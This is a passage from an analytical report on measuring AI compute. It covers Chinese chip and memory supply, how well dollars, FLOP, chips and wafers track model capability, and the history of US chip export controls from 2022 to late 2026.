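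These figures give a rough estimate of compute per Chinese wafer. About 140 candidate dies of the Ascend 950's size fit on a wafer. At 35 percent yield, about 49 of them are good, enough for 24 chips. Each chip has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so a wafer provides about 12 H100e before packaging losses, compared with 29 to 50 for TSMC's H100 wafers. If every wafer were used for Ascend 950s, 20,000 wafers a month would provide about 2.9 million H100e a year, and 45,000 would provide about 6.5 million. Both totals would halve if the yield were half as high.

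Huawei will make far less than this in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, because it lacks memory.

### China's memory and stockpiles

CXMT, founded in 2016, is China's leading maker of DRAM, the type of memory chip that manufacturers stack to make HBM. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that CXMT was preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. Analysts could eventually use its published accounts to estimate its HBM output from revenue, as they do for SK Hynix.

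For now, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM: 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes that a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much. Epoch AI treats each of SemiAnalysis' figures as the rate at the end of the year and allows five months from wafer start to finished chip. These two timing assumptions cut its estimate of how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by a factor of four, to about 240,000.

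Chinese companies have also used stockpiled parts. Before US controls on HBM sales took effect, they accumulated roughly 13 million foreign stacks of 16 gigabytes each. To estimate how much Huawei has left, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts the roughly 122 million gigabytes used for Huawei's chips in late 2024 and 2025, a figure that allows for a fifth of packages failing. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

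Huawei also stockpiled logic dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, and that a teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found TSMC dies. China's chip output in 2025 was therefore higher than its own factories could have supported. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and the output that depends on it will then end even if Chinese factories keep expanding.

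Smuggled memory is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that publish monthly revenue. It treated any unusual increase in revenue as sales of smuggled HBM, then divided by $15 per gigabyte to estimate the quantity. Epoch calls the result highly speculative because the distributors' revenue could have risen for other reasons.

### How much warning factories give

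Factories take years to plan and build, so counting them gives earlier warning than counting chips. TSMC says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. On its October 2026 earnings call, it also said that four new 3 nm fabs will start production by the end of 2028, one in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, a second in Taiwan in the first half of 2028 and one in Japan in 2028. Outsiders can therefore reasonably estimate the world's 3 nm capacity two years ahead.

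Packaging gives less warning. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025 and that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

Forecasts of parts can still be compared with forecasts of chips. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end AI chips for cloud data centers in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them, or about 22 million. If TSMC processed 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month all year, it would average about nine chips per wafer, compared with 13 for the B300. The wafer and chip forecasts are consistent if the average package gets larger, as TSMC plans.

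TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and shifting work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines, so 3 nm output can rise before any new fab opens.

The larger problem is that most advanced wafers do not become AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI chip designers combined. AI chips use about a tenth of advanced logic, so moving another tenth away from phones and other products would double the logic available for AI. Chip designers could do this without new fabs by outbidding other customers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip division recently gained 3 nm capacity after sending more AI chip designs for manufacture.

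Advanced packaging used to be a clearer sign of AI production, but ordinary server processors now need similar packaging. TSMC gives AI chips priority, so processor makers are turning to other packaging companies such as ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). Counting all advanced packaging as AI chip production would therefore overstate AI compute.

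HBM remains the best single indicator because almost all of it goes into AI chips, but counting it misses chips that use other memory, such as Groq's and Cerebras's. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips, about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, to use something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops. Huawei designed these chips for prefill, where bandwidth matters less. Adding LPDDR to the count would not help much, because nobody can tell from a memory plant's output whether the memory will go into phones or AI chips.

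## Which unit best tracks what AI systems can do?

Dollars, watts, chips and wafers all measure inputs to AI systems. Two tests show how well each unit tracks the systems' capabilities. The first holds an amount fixed, such as $100 million or 1e25 FLOP, and measures how much more capability it produces each year. The second compares developers on a single date to see whether those with more of the unit have better models. A unit can do well on one test and badly on the other.

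### A yardstick for capability

Both tests need a score that works across several years. Individual benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, usually last one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using this formula:

Expected score on a benchmark = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

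Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's slope and difficulty together. An early version used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year.

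The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can train models to do well on particular tests, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do this more than others. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch AI refits the index, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Training compute and scores

The fairest comparison is between models that one developer released together and trained on the same amount of text, because training compute then rises in proportion to the number of parameters. Meta's Llama models nearly meet these conditions.

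| Family | Models compared | Increase in training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 7 and 70 billion parameters | 10-fold | 98 to 117 |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 8 and 405 billion parameters | 50-fold | 116 to 128 |

A tenfold increase in compute raised scores by about 18 points in the Llama 2 family and about 7 in the Llama 3.1 family, so returns probably diminish as models grow.

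The relationship is much weaker when comparing models from different developers. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months after Llama 3.1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula in the first section, that is about 3.3e24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 3.8e25 for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 still scored 132, four points higher than Llama 3.1 405B.

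The Llama models also show that developers can use training compute to make a model that takes less compute to run, instead of one that scores higher. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4e23 FLOP to train. A year later, Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2e23 and scored almost the same. It has about a ninth of the parameters, so it takes far less compute to run, but Meta trained it for much longer. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers now train leading models on up to 100 times more data than would be optimal for training alone, to save compute when the models run.

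### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's usual estimate is that this compute falls about threefold a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. The 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months (about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year).

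Patel and Han ran a more controlled experiment. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

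That is slower than threefold, but the experiment may not reflect progress at the largest scale. Its largest runs used about four million times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B. Patel and Han think that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. They also argue that better recipes helped mainly by letting developers use far more compute without training breaking down, a benefit that small runs can't show.

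Effective compute adjusts a training run for this progress:

Effective compute = FLOP used × (FLOP needed in a base year ÷ FLOP needed now, for the same capability)

If today's methods need a ninth of the compute that 2024's methods needed, a run of 1e26 FLOP today counts as 9e26 FLOP in 2024 terms. In principle, this adjustment makes runs from different years comparable.

Nobody can measure the ratio directly at the frontier. A developer would have to train a model with old methods at today's scale, at enormous cost, and the old methods might fail at that scale. Leading developers also keep their best methods secret. Small errors in the yearly rate compound. Over three years, rates in the interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year would multiply the same run's FLOP by anywhere from about 6 to 150. Raw FLOP is less informative than effective compute, but two analysts with the same records will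 get similar figures for it.

### What pretraining loss adds

Analysts could avoid estimating algorithmic progress by measuring the result of pretraining. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is loss on a different scale, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

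Pachocki published the figures for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written by Cotra and Denain with Tom Cunningham for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it. Steady growth in compute would not normally produce such a jump, because returns to compute diminish.

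The jump may partly reflect delays at OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample was small. The first explanation seems more likely, though it rests on public hints about OpenAI's training runs.

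Loss and capability have moved at different times. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Over the same period, Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro. In 2026, perplexity fell sharply, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index broke from its trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation, METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output.

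In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Loss is also hard to compare between companies that use different tokens and test data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set. They also point out that a developer could manipulate perplexity, which is calculated from loss. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

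### The cost of a given score

The cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen much faster than the cost of hardware. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate, for example, that in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall in cost, much faster than the average.

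Better hardware explains only a small part of the trend. If price-performance rises 1.49-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's chip sales study, other sources account for the remaining factor of about 8.7. These include smaller models, better training and more efficient software. Some of the fall may also reflect training aimed at the tests.

Estimates vary widely with the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price falls of 24.5-fold on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, two sets of mathematics problems, and an Epoch AI range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. The 13-fold figure is a reasonable average for existing capabilities, but it does not measure the cost of reaching a score for the first time.

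### Who gains from greater efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how falling costs affect large and small developers. In their model, hardware price-performance turns dollars into FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency turns FLOP into performance:

Performance = f_a(f_h(dollars))

Here f_h is the hardware step and f_a is the algorithmic step. As either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

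Suppose that training a model with some new capability costs $1 billion today. If FLOP per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed threefold a year, the cost falls 4.5-fold a year. Three developers spend a constant $300 million, $15 million and $150,000 on each training run.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can now afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | nobody |
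| 1 | $222 million | the developer with $300 million |
| 3 | $11 million | the developer with $15 million |
| 6 | $120,000 | the developer with $150,000 |

When the middle developer reaches the capability in year 3, the largest one can train a model with 27 times the effective compute that the capability requires. Its lead over the middle developer is still 20-fold. If the largest developer also raised its budget 2.4-fold a year, matching the growth Epoch AI found in the cost of large training runs, its lead would reach about 280-fold by year 3.

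Because of the access effect, a fixed amount of FLOP or dollars does not reliably indicate a fixed capability. An analyst who wants to know when a mid-sized company could reproduce today's best models should track effective compute, or the falling cost of matching those models. Simple counts are more useful for the performance effect. If every developer benefits equally from progress, dollars or H100-equivalents in the same year are enough to predict who will reach a new capability first.

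Developers do not benefit equally from better methods. If methods improve threefold in a year and a small company's are a year behind, a larger developer's 20-fold lead in FLOP becomes a 60-fold lead in effective compute. Pilz and colleagues also describe performance ceilings, which let small developers catch up once extra performance stops being useful for a task, as with reading handwritten digits.

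Capabilities can also spread without anyone retraining the model. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. In the example above, the middle developer needed two more years than the largest one to train its own model. A company that can download an equally good model doesn't have to wait that long.

### What the final training run leaves out

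Developers use compute for much more than the final run that produces a model. They also run experiments to choose its design, generate synthetic data (text written by other models), train the model further with reinforcement learning, and serve customers' requests. Measuring a single run can therefore miss most of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. At 40 percent utilization, that capacity would perform about 2e28 FLOP in a year, and the 90-day example run of 3.1e26 FLOP would use about 1.5 percent of that total.

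Reinforcement learning can raise capability a lot without changing pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so that 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress.

The compute used to answer a question also matters. Epoch AI's data include Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two settings, one that answers directly and one that may first write up to about 32,000 tokens of reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 36 percent without the reasoning and 78 percent with it, and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 138 to 142.5. Training compute alone cannot predict this difference, because it is the same in both settings.

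### Total spending or total capacity

Yearly spending and total capacity cover the experiments, data and reinforcement learning that a measure of a single training run leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that more compute for training and inference is fundamentally what allows capabilities to advance, which is a reason to prefer these totals.

Spending tracks capability fairly well on recent evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the ECI in November 2026, and both companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. The ranking between them is less clear, because short-term deals inflate Anthropic's total and both companies spend part of their totals on serving customers.

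In theory, capacity should predict what AI systems can do more accurately than spending does, because developers train models with chips, whatever they paid for them. But public capacity figures often count chips by who owns them, not who uses them. For example, Bloomberg's report suggests that Anthropic rents some of the chips in SpaceX's Colossus data centers, in which case it would be misleading to credit all of them to SpaceX's own AI models. Spending is the better guide for companies that rent chips, and capacity is better for companies such as Google that build their own at low cost.

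Neither total guarantees a good model. In April 2025 Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 134. DeepSeek had far fewer chips, but its V3 update a month earlier scored 136, and its reasoning model R1 had scored 138 in January. Totals seem to separate the few developers with enough compute to compete at the frontier from the rest, but they seem less useful for ranking developers within each group.

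### Does the correlation mean anything?

Compute and capability have both risen for years, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The same is true of capability and the number of AI researchers. A chart of training compute against benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that compute causes progress.

Comparing models from the same date, as with the Llama families, removes most of this problem. Another method is to include release date in the analysis. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then predicted each reasoning model's ECI from its release date and its base model's perplexity. The two factors explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, ECI rose 6.9 points a year, about half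 (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved.

About half of the progress therefore came with better pretraining and half with time, a proxy for reinforcement learning and other later improvements. Among models of the same age, those with lower perplexity scored higher, which suggests that better pretraining improves capability. The result doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because better data and methods also lower perplexity. Ivanov is also unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

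In a 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If time alone explained the scores, both companies should have sped up together. Something each company did must have mattered, and nostalgebraist suggests it was large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later.

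Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, but it is also a new method. Heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, according to Epoch AI, so correlations cannot separate their effects. On WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no tools, Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress.

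The best reply to the objection comes from experiments in which researchers choose the amount of compute themselves. Pilz and colleagues cite such studies of scaling laws in language, protein structure and other fields, all of which found that performance rose predictably with compute. These experiments show that more compute lowers loss when the method stays the same. The link from lower loss to useful abilities is less predictable, and Pilz and colleagues note that particular capabilities can appear abruptly even though performance rises smoothly.

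### How quickly each unit goes out of date

The table combines threefold algorithmic progress with the hardware trends from earlier sections, which are yearly gains of 49 percent per dollar, 40 percent per watt and 35 percent per chip. The wafer figure is based on the rise from 1 H100e per die for the H100 in 2022 to 4.4 for Rubin in 2026. The last row uses Roodman's estimate.

| Fixed amount of | What it tracks best | Yearly growth in what it buys | Time until it buys ten times as much |
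|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | a model's strength after pretraining, among models of similar age | 3.0-fold | 25 months |
| H100e | how much training and experimenting a developer can do | 3.0-fold | 25 months |
| Chips | little, unless the chips are the same type | 4.1-fold | 20 months |
| Watts | how much hardware a developer's sites can run | 4.2-fold | 19 months |
| Wafers | the upper limit on world supply | 4.3-fold | 19 months |
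| Dollars spent on training | a developer's access to compute, including rented chips | 4.5-fold | 18 months |
| Dollars spent on running models | the price of capabilities that already exist | 13-fold | 11 months |

The first six rows differ by only seven months because algorithmic progress outweighs every improvement in hardware. Uncertainty about the rate of that progress matters more than the choice between these units. If algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year, a fixed amount of training FLOP would take nearly four years to achieve ten times as much, and at 5.3-fold it would take less than a year and a half. These times are probably too long for reasoning models, since the threefold rate covers only pretraining, not the gains from reinforcement learning.

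## What should chip export controls count?

An export rule has to work on the day a chip ships, because the seller must know whether that chip needs a license, whereas an analyst can revise a unit when it goes out of date. A seller who knows the exact limit can also design a new chip to fit under it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, has changed what it counts about once a year since 2022, often in response to such chips.

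The table compares five Nvidia chips on the quantities BIS has used. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it operates on. Performance density is TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, counting both directions.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
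|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### 2022: arithmetic and links

The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), aimed to slow China's military modernization, weapons design and surveillance. It required a license for any chip that met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Exporters had to use the manufacturer's highest claimed speed for dense arithmetic, so Nvidia's doubled "sparse" figures did not count. The second threshold was a link speed of 600 GB/s,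 excluding connections to memory (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

Both thresholds were at or just below the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's best-selling data center chip at the time. Link speed seemed a sensible second test because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a chip needed a license only if it met both thresholds, so one with slow enough links was exempt however fast it computed. Nvidia cut the link speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

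DeepSeek's V3 model shows how little the limit on link speed hindered a skilled buyer. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The model's 3.3e24 FLOP is about a third of what those chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit peak, which is an ordinary level of utilization. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so the slow links may have slowed training somewhat. Its engineers wrote special software to cope with them.

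The 2022 rule also measured whole machines. Under the definition that KPMG quotes, a supercomputer is a system with 100 petaflops (1e17 FLOP/s) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s would reach the 32-bit figure, and the volume is roughly that of a hall 20 metres long, 15 wide and 4 high. One commenter warned BIS that a Chinese operator could install a machine below the threshold and quietly add to it later.

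### 2023: TPP and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a test. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that this was the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. The 4,800 line now applied on its own, so the A800 and H800 needed licenses. The new rule also defined TPP more exactly:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

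Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres

The density limit closed a gap that a limit on TPP alone would have left. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that buyers could otherwise combine many smaller chips to equal a restricted one. If Nvidia had cut the H100's design into quarters, each quarter would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit. But each would have had the same density as the whole chip, 19.4, so the rule would still have restricted it.

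Export Compliance Daily gives the lines, which form two bands for data center chips.

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A seller could send China a chip in the lower band after notifying BIS, if BIS did not object. A chip below both bands needed no license.

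Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below both limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is under the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is under the 3.2 limit. The density limit forced Nvidia to waste silicon. A chip with the H20's TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres to stay under 3.2, so Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimetre die and disabled most of its arithmetic units. BIS had never counted memory, and it had stopped counting links, so the H20 could have the full 900 GB/s of link bandwidth, which Nvidia had reduced on the H800.

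### The H20 and memory

The H20 has 15 percent of an H100's TPP, but 19 percent more memory bandwidth and 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The table adds the H20 to the earlier example of one chip running a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same 8,000-token conversations and simplifying assumptions.

| Job | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read an 8,000-token prompt | 0.57 s | 3.8 s |
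| Conversations that fit in memory | 7 | 19 |
| Tokens written per second, all users | 300 | 800 |

The H20 processes prompts almost seven times more slowly than the H100 but generates text nearly three times as fast. A request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer takes about 5.0 seconds of chip time on the H20 and 3.9 on the H100, so the H20 can handle nearly 80 percent as many of these requests in the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 cost about $12,000, less than half as much as the H100. Its slow prompt processing matters even less if an operator pairs it with other chips that process the prompts, such as Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

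The H20 is as weak at training as its TPP suggests, because training keeps the arithmetic units busy. BIS wrote the 2023 limits mainly with training in mind, so they were poorly suited to a market in which reasoning models and agents were making inference a large share of all computing.

BIS first restricted sales of HBM itself in December 2024, with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), a rule aimed at Huawei. The rule covers stacks whose memory bandwidth density, meaning bandwidth divided by area, exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Each of an H100's five stacks supplies about 670 GB/s from about 121 square millimetres, or 5.5 GB/s per square millimetre, so the rule covers the memory on all current AI chips.

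The rule exempted memory already mounted beside a processor if the package's main function was processing, so Chinese companies could still import HBM inside H20s. SemiAnalysis also reported that suppliers had technically met the exemption's terms by mounting Samsung HBM beside a cheap logic die with weak solder, so that buyers could detach the memory and reuse it.

In a second step in April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. BIS sent these limits to chip companies in letters instead of publishing them as a rule. Intel told Chinese customers the limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together. Nvidia then offered China the RTX 6000D, which uses graphics memory instead of HBM. Reuters reported its memory bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s.

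The H20 ban lasted only a few months. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### Caps on total volume

None of these limits restricted how many below-threshold chips a country could buy. A million H20s would have the same TPP as 150,000 H100s and the same memory bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s.

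BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, tried to cap the total computing power exported to each country. It set no cap for close allies and kept the near-total ban on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries were each allocated 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

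The national caps had large exemptions. Companies that BIS approved as trusted operators had their own allocations, which BIS told exporters did not count against the host country's cap. Small orders were exempt too. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, any one buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Thirty such buyers could import as much in one year as the national cap allowed in three years.

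Counting in TPP also made the cap depend on number formats. Under the rules, a chip's TPP is the highest it reaches in any format, so a B300 counts as 54,000 because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic. The national cap would have allowed about 14,600 B300s. At 8 bits, those chips match about 33,000 H100s, so a country that trained at 8 bits would have received a third less compute by buying the newer B300s instead of H100s.

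In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### The H200 terms

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) committed BIS to considering each application to sell chips to China on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the MI325X, an AMD chip that BIS named as eligible, a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS appears to have set the limits to fit that chip.

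This was the first published chip limit to combine arithmetic with memory bandwidth. Only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026 qualified, which removed the incentive for companies such as Nvidia to design new chips for China to fit the threshold. The limits do not cover memory capacity, which is 256 gigabytes on the MI325X and 141 on the H200, though a chip's capacity must match what the exporter declared.

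An American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. It must list remote users in China and several other countries.

The volume cap limits a chip's shipments to China to half of its shipments to American customers, counted from the chip's launch. BIS wrote the cap in TPP, but because it compares sales of the same chip, the TPP cancels out and the limit is one chip for China for every two in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have sent 500,000 to China, with ten times the TPP allowed by a national cap under the diffusion rule. A chip's volume cap stops growing once American buyers move to newer chips.

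China set limits of its own. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American license reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside mainland China.

In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. At $26,000 to $35,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought roughly 70,000 to 90,000 H200s. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data center revenue from China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

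### Rented compute and the position in late 2026

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In 2023 a commenter warned BIS that companies could bypass the controls by renting compute, and BIS replied that it shared the concern. It acted three years later with a new rule, which it described as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply chips if they know a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to each data center, or to a group of data centers that share work over a network. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license.

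Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s, three racks of GB300s, or one rack of Rubin chips. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 1e25 FLOP. The limit therefore makes it hard to train a leading model in one place. It restricts inference less, because a company can serve its users from several unconnected data centers.

The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Which chips need a license still depends on TPP and density. The H200 route remains in the regulations, though Nvidia is not using it.

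Members of Congress have proposed other measures:

- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over rented compute.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the same month, would let Congress block individual chip sales, as it can with arms sales.
- The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies serve American customers before buyers in embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its 2025 defense bill, but the final law left it out. The supply certification in the H200 rule has a similar aim.

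Any bill that has not become law will lapse when the next Congress begins in January 2027.

### Controls that act at the fab

Limits on chip sales do not affect the chips that China makes for itself. To limit those, BIS restricts chipmaking tools, using physical measures. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covers immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, if they can align one layer with the next to within 2.4 nanometres, a measure called overlay. The wider rules also restrict supplies to any Chinese fab that makes logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, whatever the chips are for.

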